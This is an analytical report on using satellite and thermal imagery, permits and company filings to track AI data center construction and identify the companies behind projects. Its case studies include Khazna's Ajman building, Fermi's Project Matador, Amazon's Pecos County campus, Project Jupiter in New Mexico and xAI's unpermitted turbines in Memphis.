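Commissioning is the easiest stage to get wrong, as Epoch AI found at Abilene, but thermal images can help. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight in Vineland, New Jersey, on March 9, 2026. SynMax sells satellite-based data on energy and data center projects. One 50 MW building there was reported as "operational", with a startup date of October 2025, and its rooftop cooling equipment was in place. But the equipment was uniformly cold in the thermal images, so SynMax concluded that the building was not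 yet running. A single flight can't rule out a little activity inside, but a cold roof is hard to reconcile with anything close to 50 MW of computing.

Analysts can also use the timeline of one building to forecast the next. Epoch AI expects Google to add a fourth building in Omaha because the company has cleared enough land for one. It assumes that foundation work started at the end of May 2026 and that the building will take 20 months from then, as the third one did, which gives a date of January 2028. The weakest assumption is that construction will continue. SynMax reports only one cancellation among energy projects totaling 136 GW that had reached land clearing, so clearing is a good sign that a developer is serious. But some of those projects may still be canceled, and the wait between clearing and the first structure can be very long.

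### Ajman's steel structures

Khazna Data Centers, a large developer in the Middle East, announced the Ajman project in October 2024. The company planned a 100 MW building with 20 data halls and a footprint of 100,000 square meters. The Federation compared Khazna's announcements with free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | Nearest image |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Ground broken, completion in 15 months, operational by the third quarter of 2025 | October 14, 2024: site outline and the beginnings of a road |
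| April 21, 2025 | "Steel structures" complete, initial phase due in December 2026 | April 3, 2025: foundations unfinished, bare ground to the east |
| July–September 2025 | Opening date given in October 2024 | August 22, 2025: steel nearly complete, foundation still exposed at the eastern end |

The groundbreaking claim was accurate, and work had started even earlier. An image from May 3, 2024, already shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. Khazna had not yet named the site, and an outsider could not have told from the image that a data center was coming. The Federation could interpret the image only by going back through the archive after the announcement.

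The opening date was doubtful from the beginning. In a release carried in Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*, the company promised completion in 15 months and operation by the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months from October 2024 is January 2026, so the company could meet both dates only if the first halls opened before the whole building was finished. The Federation calls the schedule aggressive compared with the usual 18 to 30 months. The project was under way by May 2024, so finishing in January 2026 would have taken at least 20 months, which is fast but not absurd. By spring 2025, the images made a third-quarter opening look impossible.

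The claim about steel is the most interesting discrepancy. The nearest image was taken 18 days before the announcement, and a large crew can do a lot in that time, so the later images are stronger evidence. They show workers still covering the dark base layer with concrete in late May and June, and the thin metal frame only nearing completion in August. By November 13, workers had made significant progress on the roof.

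The Federation accepts that Khazna may have meant something other than the frame by "steel structures". Khazna may also have meant only the steel for the "initial project phase", which the release published by Mid-East.Info mentions right after the completed steel. Or the steel may have been ready at a factory. But a reader would naturally take the phrase to cover the whole building, and MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* reported it that way. The images show that the claim was false in this ordinary sense in April 2025, though they can't show whether anyone at Khazna meant to mislead.

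In April 2025 Khazna said the initial phase would open in December 2026, at least 15 months after the original opening date. The Federation considers the new date much more realistic. It suspects that companies care more about marketing early in a project and revise their estimates as it goes on.

Later announcements about Ajman contain little information about construction. Uptime Institute's *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents*, from February 2026, covers the building's design on paper. Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, a commercial profile, still lists the first phase for December 2026. It also says the steel was completed in early or mid-2026, a year after Khazna's claim, but provides no image or document to support this.

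### Project Matador

Fermi America, co-founded by former Texas governor Rick Perry, went public in October 2025 and raised $746 million. It planned to build the world's largest data center campus, Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas. Thomas (2026) reports in *The World's Largest Data Center Is Running Into Trouble*, published by the data service Cleanview, that Fermi told investors the first million square feet would open by April 2026 and the campus would have 1 GW of power by the end of that year. The company later raised its target for the whole campus from 11 GW to 17 GW.

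Cleanview's images show that workers began clearing the land in the month Fermi went public. By April 2026 the site looked essentially the same as it had in February. Fermi had not begun above-ground construction on any of the data center buildings.

Fermi's own descriptions were more positive, but inconsistent. In early February, after rumors of layoffs, chief executive Toby Neugebauer said the company had completed its first phase so fast that it paused work while it waited for an air permit. *Fermi pauses data center construction* (Cuviello, 2026) quotes him joking about avoiding a "speeding ticket" from the state regulator. The permit had arrived by February 25, when Fermi posted a photo whose caption called the first phase "almost complete". In April its website again described the initial phase as complete.

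"First phase" could have meant preparing the ground. Bisnow's *Rick Perry's Fermi Loses $150M In Construction Funding From Prospective Tenant* reports that Fermi told investors in late 2025 it would begin vertical construction by the end of that year if it signed a tenant. The tenant withdrew in December, so anyone who followed the company's financial statements had reason to expect an empty site. The images settled the question for everyone else, including people who had seen only the website.

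Cleanview also compared Matador with other campuses six months after construction began. At that age, Abilene had one finished building shell and a second building getting its roof. The comparison shows how far behind Matador was, though it is a little unfair as a test of competence because Crusoe had a customer at Abilene and Fermi had none. SynMax's images also showed Matador lagging. Its *Vulcan* notes that Goodnight, a smaller Crusoe project in the same region, began clearing land about a month after Matador and had its first structures by February 18, 2026. SynMax's reviewers had seen no structures at Matador six months into the work. SynMax then used the two sites to promote a new weekly progress score, but it had calculated the score retroactively, so the score describes the stall well but isn't evidence that SynMax predicted it.

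Neugebauer defended the project in an interview for Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026). He conceded that he might have misunderstood the supply chain for cooling equipment, saying, "I will accept that as a failure," and acknowledged that the project couldn't move forward without a tenant. The chief financial officer had already told analysts in March that further construction would wait for a lease and financing. In February, the company had instead blamed the permit. Satellite images could show that work had stopped, but not which explanation was right.

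Neugebauer lost his job the day after the interview. Bisnow's *Trump-Linked Data Center REIT Fermi Faces Doubts About Its Future* describes a second report, published at about the same time by Fuzzy Panda, an anonymous short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls). That report also stressed the lack of construction, and Fermi's shares dropped 21%.

*Fermi Inc. Outlines Fermi 2.0 Strategic Evolution* (2026), the May results release from Fermi America's new management, still described construction as "progressing on schedule". This can only refer to a revised schedule, since Fermi had already disclosed that it no longer expected to reach its 2026 power target.

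Much of Fermi's spending doesn't appear in the images. The company invested $759.5 million in property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fermi America's *Fermi Announces New Agreements with Investment-Grade Hyperscaler* (2026). Much of a power project's cost can go into turbines and other equipment that stays in factories for months. Fermi America's *Fermi Announces Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reported the receipt of three large gas turbines in August. A company can therefore have bought a lot of equipment while its site is empty, but the data center buildings are still late.

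By November 2026 Fermi's prospects had improved. It had ended a lease signed in August with TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, but an unnamed large customer had agreed to prepay $200 million toward 600 MW of power. According to Ashraf's *FRMI Stock Clocks Best Day Ever After Report Names Amazon*, the Financial Times identified the customer as Amazon. The customer plans to build its own data centers on the site. There was still no final lease, and Fermi America was working with Texas Tech University, which owns much of the land, on conditions that must be met before vertical construction. Opponents were challenging the air permits in court.

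Fermi planned to have crews on the site by December 1 and to deliver the first power in mid-2027. Delivering power is a separate milestone from opening a data center. Thomas estimated in April that the first buildings could open in May 2027 if Fermi found a tenant immediately and matched Abilene, where the first phase took 13 months from the start of vertical construction. Thirteen months from December 2026 would be January 2028.

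### SynMax and the 40% of projects at risk

On April 16, 2026, the Financial Times reported SynMax's finding that about 40% of American data center projects due in 2026 risked running more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* gives two examples, both Texas sites for OpenAI. The Shackelford County campus is supposed to have ten buildings and 1.4 GW, with delivery in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but considered 2027 more realistic. The 1.2 GW site in Milam County also had only one building under construction.

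The developers denied any delay. OpenAI said its construction program was on schedule, Oracle said the same of each data center it was developing for OpenAI, and SB Energy, the developer in Milam County, predicted one of the fastest builds of its kind. None of the quoted statements gives a date for a particular building. The companies may have been measuring themselves against private contract schedules, so the denials could be true even if the public dates could not be met. But Tom's Hardware also reports that construction executives complained of a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters, which supports SynMax's claim of delays.

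Coverage was inconsistent about what the 40% is a share of. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* applies it to US data center projects in general, while the Tom's Hardware headline applies it to AI data center sites. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* says about 40% of "2026 energy projects" are already behind schedule, which is a stronger claim about a broader group.

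SynMax's "delay" is a forecast. The company records when crews clear the land and when the first structure goes up, then calculates the earliest, median and latest opening dates from the history of earlier projects. It compares these with the announced date, which for one building was June 30, 2026. Crews had cleared the land there by September 3, 2025, and the first structures were up by March 3, 2026. SynMax's median forecast was April 20, 2027, about ten months after the announced date. The building hadn't missed any deadline when SynMax published this forecast.

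The announced date can also be imprecise. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) explains that it comes either from what a company told investors or from IIR Energy, a partner firm that tracks industrial projects. Many of these dates are precise only to the quarter. Several of SynMax's examples use June 30, 2026, which looks like a default for "second quarter". Rounding could therefore explain an apparent delay of three months, but not one of ten months.

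Unlike most commercial services, SynMax has published a test of its forecasts. *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* revisits a list from September 8, 2025, of 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that IIR Energy expected to open by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW opened on time. The forecasts were best at identifying unrealistic opening dates. Twelve projects had announced dates earlier than SynMax's earliest forecast, and eleven of them were late, with an average delay of 282 days across the group.

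But these were only 12 of 168 projects. In a broader group of 100 projects with announced dates before SynMax's median forecast, 69% of the capacity was late. Predicting a delay for every project on the list would have been right about half the capacity, so SynMax's method did better than that, but not by a huge margin. The test also relies on reported startup dates, and reported startups can be wrong, as at Vineland.

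The share of projects that run late is not a reliable forecast for the whole industry, because a list of announced projects can be wrong about half its sites and still be nearly right about total capacity. In the same test, about 10 GW opened in the period, close to the 11 GW on the original list, because projects that weren't on the list made up for most of the shortfall.

Sightline Climate, another research firm, found that more than a quarter of 110 data centers due in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). This is lower than SynMax's 40%, but the two firms used different lists and covered different years, so the figures don't show that delays are getting worse.

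SynMax sells its data mainly to investors, suppliers and energy companies. Subscribers can propose sites for one or two drone flights a week, and the company encourages them to check the projects they have bet the most on, so the sites in its published examples probably aren't typical. A customer who loses money on a bad forecast may cancel, which gives SynMax a reason to be careful with individual projects. But a dramatic total in the Financial Times is good advertising, and outsiders can't check it because only customers can see the list behind it.

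### Cleanview's count of construction starts

Cleanview tracks something simpler, the month when vertical construction began on each building. Its analysts check new images of American campuses every month. Cleanview defines a start as "the foundation and steel, not land clearing", so Matador didn't count as a start in April despite the money Fermi had raised. SynMax's "first structures" may come slightly later, since a foundation can be in place for weeks before any steel goes up.

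| Period in 2026 | New capacity started | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| April–June | 11.7 GW | 96 |
| July–September | 8.4 GW | 65 |
| October | 4.6 GW | not given |

Cleanview published these figures in November, after an election in which several candidates for governor had promised to pause data center construction. Cleanview says it is too early to call the 28% drop in the third quarter a trend, and October was the second-biggest month on record, though the drop could look like a response to public opposition.

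Large buildings make the quarterly totals volatile. Three buildings in West Virginia, Michigan and Texas accounted for 1.6 GW of the October total. If crews had begun those three a month earlier, the third quarter would have had 10 GW of starts, and the drop would have been 14%. A few weeks of cloud over a large campus could also shift a recorded start from one quarter to the next. The number of buildings started is less sensitive to these shifts, and it fell by about a third.

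Cleanview counted 58 GW under construction, compared with 65 GW already operating. Unlike SynMax, it doesn't need an announced opening date to count a start, which removes a major source of error. But knowing that construction has started doesn't help much to predict when a building will open. The Shackelford County campus appears to be the same one that Thomas used as an example of good progress when criticizing Matador. It was well advanced for a site where work had begun only six months before, but it could still open long after the date its developers had promised.

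Cleanview also sells its data, and its free figures advertise the paid database. It has built its reputation partly on exclusive findings, such as linking Amazon to a gas plant in West Texas. Describing its work on Matador, Cleanview says "there's only so much you can learn from public records". That is true, but it also promotes the satellite data Cleanview sells.

### China and other places with few permits

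The Ajman study relied on images and company announcements but no permits, as is common outside the United States. The Federation recommends satellite monitoring particularly for less transparent countries, and names China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Its guide illustrates a main data hall with an image of an Alibaba data center in Zhangjiakou, China.

If analysts know where a Chinese campus is, they can tell from images alone when construction began, how large the buildings are and which stage each has reached. If an image shows the cooling equipment clearly, they can also make a rough estimate of power with Epoch AI's model. But there may be no permit or company disclosure to check their findings against. The images don't show the chips or who owns them, and the building may not be for AI, since an ordinary cloud data center can look much the same.

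Sales records can fill part of this gap, but only for a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that attributes about 1.12 million AI chips to China without identifying the companies that own them. That many chips would need over 1 GW, by their rule of thumb that 10 MW supports about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The chips could be on one campus, which would be hard to miss, or spread over more than a hundred 10 MW sites.

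The same problem affects proposals for international agreements on AI. Some researchers want governments to limit the development of the most powerful AI systems, and each side would need to check that the others were complying. Koopmanschap and Barten examine eight such proposals, six of which include satellite surveillance. In most of these proposals, governments would declare their AI chips and inspectors would monitor the chips. Satellites would help find undeclared sites. The Federation points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The agency has a team that analyzes satellite images of nuclear facilities.

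According to the technical papers, satellite images can show less than that comparison might suggest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both ordinary and infrared satellite surveillance as highly feasible and estimates that each could be ready in under a year. It also describes satellites as unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and notes that they may have trouble telling them apart from other industrial buildings. Infrared could help show which sites are running, because a data center whose chips run constantly may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day.

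*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using images together with inspections, so that an unexplained building leads to a visit. Inspectors could also borrow the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design, to make sure a declared data center has no hidden rooms full of chips. The right role for satellites seems to be narrowing a whole country down to a list of places that inspectors then need to enter.

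Even that would not find everything, because a government that wanted to cheat could put chips in a building that already uses a lot of electricity. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether states could put the chips under the sea, and notes that it is unclear whether this would work at the scale needed to train the most advanced models.

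Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as AI needs fewer chips, the search for hidden sites will fail before any other part of an agreement. They also think tracking new chips could make the search easier. If every new chip went from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search only for the chips that existed when the agreement began. Satellites would then be most useful for finding a large new campus, because its builders would have to clear land, pour foundations and put up steel in full view for many months. But if a government moved existing chips into an old factory, the only visible change might be new cooling equipment on the roof.

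## Pecos County and Santa Teresa: finding the company behind a project

Satellite images can show a building's progress, but the name of the company that will use it usually has to come from written records. Often no single record gives both the site and the user. The power plant may be listed in one state database under a developer's name and the buildings in another under the owner's, so researchers look for a detail that two records share. At GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, they found one within days. At Project Jupiter in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, the county had the names of six companies before it voted on the project, but residents could not tell from them who would use the campus.

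### An air permit without a customer

In August 2025, Pacifico Energy (2025) announced GW Ranch, a plan for a gas-fired power plant on a site of more than 8,000 acres that would supply 5 GW to data centers without connecting to the Texas grid. The developer named no customer. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's summary of the air permit application, *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, doesn't name one either and describes the plant's only customer as "an on-site data center campus". It gives the applicant as Pacifico GW LLC and the location as Highway 18, about 17 miles north of Fort Stockton. The proposed emissions include 33,212,284.72 tons of greenhouse gases a year.

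Texas granted the permit in January 2026 for 35 turbines totaling 7.65 GW. Pacifico Energy called the site "partner-ready", which suggests that it was still looking for a customer. If it still needed one, it had a reason to promise early dates. The company promised first power in the first half of 2027, although five months earlier it had planned to deliver its first gigawatt in 2028.

The emissions figure is a legal maximum, and plants rarely emit as much as their permits allow. Still, it is well above the emissions of the dirtiest American power plant in 2024, a coal plant in Alabama that emitted a little over 20 million tons of carbon dioxide, according to Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*. Some reports, including CTV News's, put GW Ranch's limit at more than 30 million metric tonnes. This is the same amount in different units, since the permit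 uses American tons of 2,000 pounds.

In January nobody outside the company could tell whether the plant would be built. The Texas Tribune reported that Texas had 102 gas power projects still acquiring land, permits and contracts, and only 11 under construction. Gabriel Collins, an energy researcher at Rice University, warned that some developers' publicity exaggerated their technical and financial abilities.

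### Amazon's registration, field by field

On August 4, 2026, Amazon registered a new building in Pecos County with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, which reviews large projects for disability access. The table lists the main fields of the public record, the department's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026).

| Field | Entry | How useful it is |
|---|---|---|
| Project and building | Pecos County Data Center, Building B | Implies at least one other building |
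| Address | 6000 TX-18, Fort Stockton | Gives the road, but not a precise spot in open country |
| Owner | Amazon Data Services, Seattle | The strongest evidence of who is behind the project |
| Tenant | Not assigned | Doesn't rule out an outside customer for the computing |
| Size | 189,060 square feet | Probably accurate, as other Amazon buildings match it |
| Estimated cost | $300 million | A round figure that can't include AI servers |
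| Start and completion | August 1 and December 1, 2026 | Plans, and not very plausible ones |
| Architect | Gensler, Houston | Weak evidence, since a large firm has many clients |

At Epoch AI's standard cost per gigawatt, $300 million would pay for only about 8 MW of finished data center, so the filing must leave out most of the equipment.

The start date is three days before the registration, and the completion date allows only four months for a large building in a remote county. A day later Amazon registered buildings of the same size and cost in Wharton County, under the code name Project Eagle, and the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2026) lists a full year of construction for those. The Pecos dates may cover only part of the work, or someone may have filled in the form carelessly, so the registration shows only that Amazon wanted to start soon. Cleanview expects the second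 building to open in 2027.

The repeated size could help with other searches. If an unfamiliar company registered a 189,060-square-foot, $300 million data center in Texas, Amazon would be the first owner to suspect. But Amazon's forms also contain mistakes that can make a search miss a filing. One filing lists a Project Eagle building on "Eaglewood Dr", and a second lists another on "Eaglewod Rd". The second filing also pairs Amazon's Seattle postcode with Houston, Texas. A search for part of the street name, or for the owner's telephone number, would find both filings.

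### Joining the two files

The air permit summary and the building registration both mention Highway 18 near Fort Stockton, but the permit summary doesn't mention Amazon and the registration doesn't mention Pacifico. The two agencies also don't share an identification number for the site.

A shared highway isn't enough, because a company could be building miles away on the same road. Cleanview's *Scoop* describes how its researchers then looked for the project in satellite images and saw that land clearing had begun at the site described in the air permit. Amazon's three registrations gave a start date in the same week. This was strong evidence but not proof, because Pacifico might have been clearing the land for its power plant while Amazon built on a neighboring ranch and waited for grid power.

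Cleanview then asked Amazon about the project. On August 7, three days after the registration, Amazon confirmed that it had acquired the site and planned to buy the plant's power. Cleanview later said it had identified the company in only a few hours, after spending thousands of hours building its database.

Amazon's official statement the following Monday confirmed only part of what Cleanview had published, though Cleanview says it verified everything. The statement confirms a campus with on-site generation and discusses water and jobs, but the capacity, number of turbines and emissions still come only from Pacifico's permit. Cleanview's later description of Amazon as "planning to build" the gas plant is imprecise, since Pacifico is the developer and Amazon is the buyer of the power. The records and the statement don't show who will own the turbines in the long run, how many buildings Amazon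 will put up or which chips they will hold.

The San Antonio Current reports that Amazon can obtain minor air permits for the data centers because the gas plant is technically a separate entity. Anyone who searched the air permits only for Amazon's name could therefore miss nearly all of the pollution.

### 75 MW per building and 7.65 GW of turbines

Most headlines about GW Ranch used 7.65 GW, the nameplate capacity, which is the most that all 35 turbines could produce together. Cleanview later clarified in its story that the permit also describes a nominal delivered output of 5 GW. Pacifico's original plan called for two spare units, but two average turbines account for only about 0.4 GW of the difference. The rest could include further reserves, maintenance, and losses in hot weather.

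Neither number gives the IT power of Amazon's campus. Cleanview lists the second building at 75 MW, and its entry for Building 10, expected in 2030, has the same capacity and floor area. A separate entry gives 4,000 MW for an ["Expansion"] with no opening date. If there are ten buildings before the expansion, the totals are:

3 registered buildings × 75 MW = 225 MW

10 listed buildings × 75 MW = 750 MW

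750 MW + 4,000 MW = 4,750 MW

The three buildings that Amazon registered in August would use about 3% of the nameplate capacity, or 4.5% of the delivered output. The full list comes close to 5 GW, which suggests that Cleanview based the expansion on the planned power supply. Amazon's three registrations don't indicate a campus of that size.

The listings don't specify whether 75 MW means IT power or facility power. If it is IT power, a peak PUE of 1.2 would raise each building's demand to 90 MW and the total for all listed buildings to 5.7 GW, more than the plant is supposed to deliver. Facility power seems the better reading, which would put each building's IT power at about 63 MW. The registration contains no power figure, so Cleanview must have obtained or estimated the 75 MW some other way.

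### Six companies in Doña Ana County

Project Jupiter produced plenty of records before anyone announced its users. An August bond resolution (Doña Ana County, 2025) names six Delaware companies: Yucca Growth Infrastructure, Green Chile Ventures, and Red Chiles A, B, C and D. It describes four data centers and a microgrid, a private power system for the site. The matching number of Red Chiles and data centers suggests one shell company per building. The resolution also mentions "the tenant" that would equip the buildings, but doesn't identify it.

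The county commission approved tax exemptions for the project on September 19, 2025. Paterson's *The Santa Teresa Data Center* reports that the promoters did not mention OpenAI, Oracle or SoftBank at their public meetings before the vote. By September 24, Jackson (2025) had reported in *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* that New Mexico was one of OpenAI's new sites. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* connected that announcement to Project Jupiter. Residents learned the most important names within a week after the key vote.

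The day before the vote, the contractors Clayco and Kiewit notified the EPA that they would disturb 600 acres, starting on October 1. The filing revealed who would build the campus and how soon, but an outsider couldn't identify the tenant from the contractors' names, because contractors work for many clients.

The air permit applications, dated November 2025, came from an unfamiliar company, Acoma LLC, but the link was much easier to establish here. In the field for a parent company, Acoma, LLC (2025) entered Yucca Growth Infrastructure, one of the six names in the county resolution. It listed both companies at the same Austin suite, and one official's e-mail address ended in "forgejupiter.com". Paterson noticed that Acoma also shared a street address with BorderPlex Digital Assets, the project's original promoter.

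Other fields were misleading. Letters from the state, such as the New Mexico Environment Department's *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2026), address Dan McGuire as operations manager of "Doña Ana County", at the developer's suite in Austin. The application named the county as the power plants' owner and Acoma as their operator. In bond deals of this kind, a county commonly takes formal title so that the project qualifies for tax relief. McGuire was the official with the "forgejupiter.com" address, so a database that copied the state's letter would have listed the wrong employer for him.

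The bond amounts can also be misleading. Doña Ana County's *Bond Purchase Agreement* (2025) covers $15 billion of bonds and names Yucca Growth Infrastructure Purchaser, LLC as the buyer. The developer's side thus appears to be buying the bonds issued for its own project, so the amount doesn't mean the county borrowed $15 billion from the public. Truthout's *Secretive New Mexico Data Center Plan Races Forward Despite Community Pushback* reports that the commission authorized up to $165 billion in total. Epoch AI estimates the campus's capital cost at $66.3 billion.

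The Pueblo of Acoma, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, had not consented to Acoma LLC's use of its name. After its governor, Charles Riley, objected publicly, the developers agreed in April 2026 to use the parent company's name instead, KANW (2026) reported. They filed a new application that month, and the state sent its reply to Yucca Growth Infrastructure in San Jose, California. A search for "Acoma" or the Austin suite would find the old power plants but could easily miss the current one.

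### What the redactions hid

Trinity Consultants, which prepared the first applications, asked the state on November 14, 2025, to keep the turbine models confidential for 60 days, saying disclosure could harm business transactions. That was plausible, because the developers had not settled on their turbines, and a seller who knew their plans might have demanded a higher price. States protect some confidential business information by law, but their rules vary.

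But a turbine's model also affects how much fuel it burns and what it emits. Without knowing the model, outsiders can't compare the applicant's emission figures with the manufacturer's data. *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access to Project Jupiter* (Buffalo's Fire, 2025) reports that the law center complained in December about large redactions, which it said limited the public's ability to comment.

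Paterson obtained the redacted applications through a public records request and could still read the estimated emissions and power capacities, which were enough to raise serious questions. In December the New Mexico Environment Department's *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2025) noted that the East Microgrid, one of two planned plants, could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The applicant wanted a limit of 248.9 tons, just below the 250 tons that would trigger a stricter review. The state considered the 1.1-ton margin unenforceable in practice, an objection that doesn't depend on who made the turbines.

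Equipment labels can also indicate what kind of turbines a project plans to use. An application page that Acoma, LLC (2025) saved in mid-December lists units TUR-F-1 to TUR-F-7, TUR-H-1 and TUR-H-2. F and H are classes of large gas turbines, and H-class machines are newer and usually larger. The labels therefore suggest up to seven F-class and two H-class turbines.

Cleanview's *Stargate Project Jupiter* found the specifications in the filings consistent with two General Electric models, one in each class. The unredacted equipment table, printed on January 21, 2026, a week after the 60 days had ended, lists Siemens models in the same classes. Getting the manufacturer wrong hardly affects a rough power estimate, but it would mislead anyone trying to trace the orders or predict deliveries.

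Even the full table is easy to misread. It lists nine turbines, with a footnote explaining that the developer would install one of two combinations:

7 × 244.5 MW = 1,711.5 MW

(4 × 244.5 MW) + (2 × 340.8 MW) = 1,659.6 MW

Adding all nine turbines gives 2,393 MW, about 40% more than the larger option. The state's legal notice made this mistake more likely by listing seven turbines of one type "and" two of the other. The notice for the second plant, in the New Mexico Environment Department's *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2026), has a different error. The notice gives the location as 4.1 miles southwest of Santa Teresa, but its coordinates fall roughly 30 miles inside Mexico. Changing one digit of the latitude, from 31.3233 to 31.8233, would put them near the site.

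### Fuel cells and the October documents

This work on the turbines became obsolete on April 27, 2026, when Oracle (2026) and BorderPlex replaced them with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) estimates the planned IT power at 1,750 MW. That is exactly 2.45 GW divided by 1.4, the peak PUE that Epoch AI often assumes, so the estimate appears to assume that none of the fuel cells are spares. If some are, the IT power would be lower.

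In October, Oracle offered to cut the plant's greenhouse gas emissions from 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*, the cut would come partly from a cap on fuel cell output and would not change the planned IT capacity. If the 8.8 million figure was based on full output all year and emissions are proportional to output, the new limit corresponds to an average of about 1.6 GW. Average consumption is usually well below capacity, so that average could still be compatible with Epoch AI's estimate.

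The offer came a day after opponents asked the hearing officer to dismiss the application. Their motion relied on thousands of pages the state had just released. KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) quotes an e-mail in which a state attorney questioned whether the original modeling assumptions were "defensible". Updated modeling had doubled the predicted pollutant concentrations. Oracle attributed its changes to the state's technical questions and public concerns. The tenant was publicly known by then, and the important disclosures were about air pollution.

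The buildings went up faster than the paperwork suggested. Cleanview saw only foundations in April and thought the first buildings were unlikely to open before mid-2027. Epoch AI saw structural work in June. It had estimated the completion date of the whole site by adding a year to the stormwater permit's end date, December 31, 2027. By October the buildings were nearly complete, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026), but work on the power plant had not started because it still had no air permit. The public hearing was due to begin on December 7. Nobody could have predicted this from the stormwater date, which applies to ground disturbance and not to the start of computing.

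### Shared addresses, speculative permits and resold land

Two companies at one address may have the same owner, or only the same landlord, lawyer or mail service. Acoma's shared address with BorderPlex was a useful lead, but the building has a suite 15041, so it presumably has other tenants. The parent company field was far better evidence because the applicant itself had stated the relationship. Without such a field, a researcher would want a second match that is unlikely to be a coincidence, such as an officer's name together with a private telephone number.

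A developer's name can also lead to the wrong customer. *Developer behind Amazon's Pecos County data center approaches Brewster County officials* (Cantrell, 2026) reports that Pacifico met officials in neighboring Brewster County in September 2026 about a possible project similar to GW Ranch. Amazon is not necessarily behind this one too, because Pacifico had spent months promoting GW Ranch without a public customer and could be doing the same again. An air permit for the new site would show that Pacifico was serious enough to apply, but it would reveal little about who might buy the power.

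Land sales create the opposite problem, because a name that was once correct can become outdated. Pacifico GW LLC applied to build at GW Ranch, and its name remained on the air permit after Amazon acquired the site. A deed search in early 2026 might have found the previous owner but missed Amazon. Researchers therefore need to date each link between a company and a project, and check it again after a sale, a new permit application or a change of tenant.

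## Memphis and Southaven: counting unpermitted gas turbines

xAI was running gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first campus in Memphis, Tennessee, months before it applied for an air permit. Without the application that researchers could start from at GW Ranch and Project Jupiter, outsiders had to count the turbines from the air. They did the same when xAI installed more turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second campus, Colossus 2.

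An unpermitted turbine may still be legal. Officials in both places considered temporary turbines exempt from needing an air permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organization with members near both sites, disagrees, and its lawsuit over the Southaven turbines is still in court.

### Thirty-five turbines at Colossus 1

The local Chamber of Commerce announced the project on June 5, 2024, after officials had negotiated privately with xAI for months. xAI began installing turbines shortly afterward, and neighbors noticed them, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers now represent the NAACP against the company.

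On August 1, 2024, the law center sent a public records request to the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, for any permits for the site. The department found none. Because the request was for a site rather than a company, the clerk was less likely to miss permits filed under another name, such as CTC Property LLC, the subsidiary through which xAI had leased the land. xAI's January 2025 application for a permit for 15 turbines also supports the department's reply.

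The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that 16 turbines, totaling about 105 MW, were powering Colossus 1 in August 2024. By March 31, 2025, there were 35, totaling 421.4 MW. The number of turbines had roughly doubled, while their capacity had quadrupled. If the first 16 were still there, the 19 new ones averaged almost 17 MW each, compared with less than 7 MW for the old ones.

The count of 35 turbines came from aerial photographs. SouthWings, a group that arranges flights for environmental organizations, flew a photographer over the site on March 31, and the law center announced it in April. Days later, Mayor Paul Young said only 15 of the turbines were running, the same number as in xAI's permit application.

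The photographs couldn't prove the mayor wrong, because they showed that the turbines were there but not whether they were running. Some coverage, including NewsOne's *NAACP Says It Will Sue Elon Musk's AI Company*, still said the flight had found up to 35 turbines "operating". To check the mayor's claim, the law center arranged another flight with a thermal camera. The images, which it dates to April 24, showed more than 30 turbines running. They don't show how many were running on the day the mayor spoke, but for his claim to have been right too, xAI would have had to start at least 16 more turbines in about two weeks.

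The health department held a public meeting on the permit the next day. Hundreds of people came, and every commenter opposed the permit. On June 17 the NAACP notified xAI that it intended to sue. By then, officials had cited an exemption that allowed turbines to run for up to 364 days without a permit, according to an Associated Press report that NewsOne quotes. Patrick Anderson, an attorney at the law center, replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. If the limit applied to each turbine separately, only any turbines that had arrived within 12 days of the original announcement had exceeded it. xAI said its temporary units complied with all applicable laws.

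The health department approved the permit for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025, and xAI removed the unpermitted ones. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI removed 20 turbines and got permits for "the remaining 15". But according to the NAACP, the permit covers a different set of turbines, including other models. Later images therefore may not show 15 of the same machines as images from the spring.

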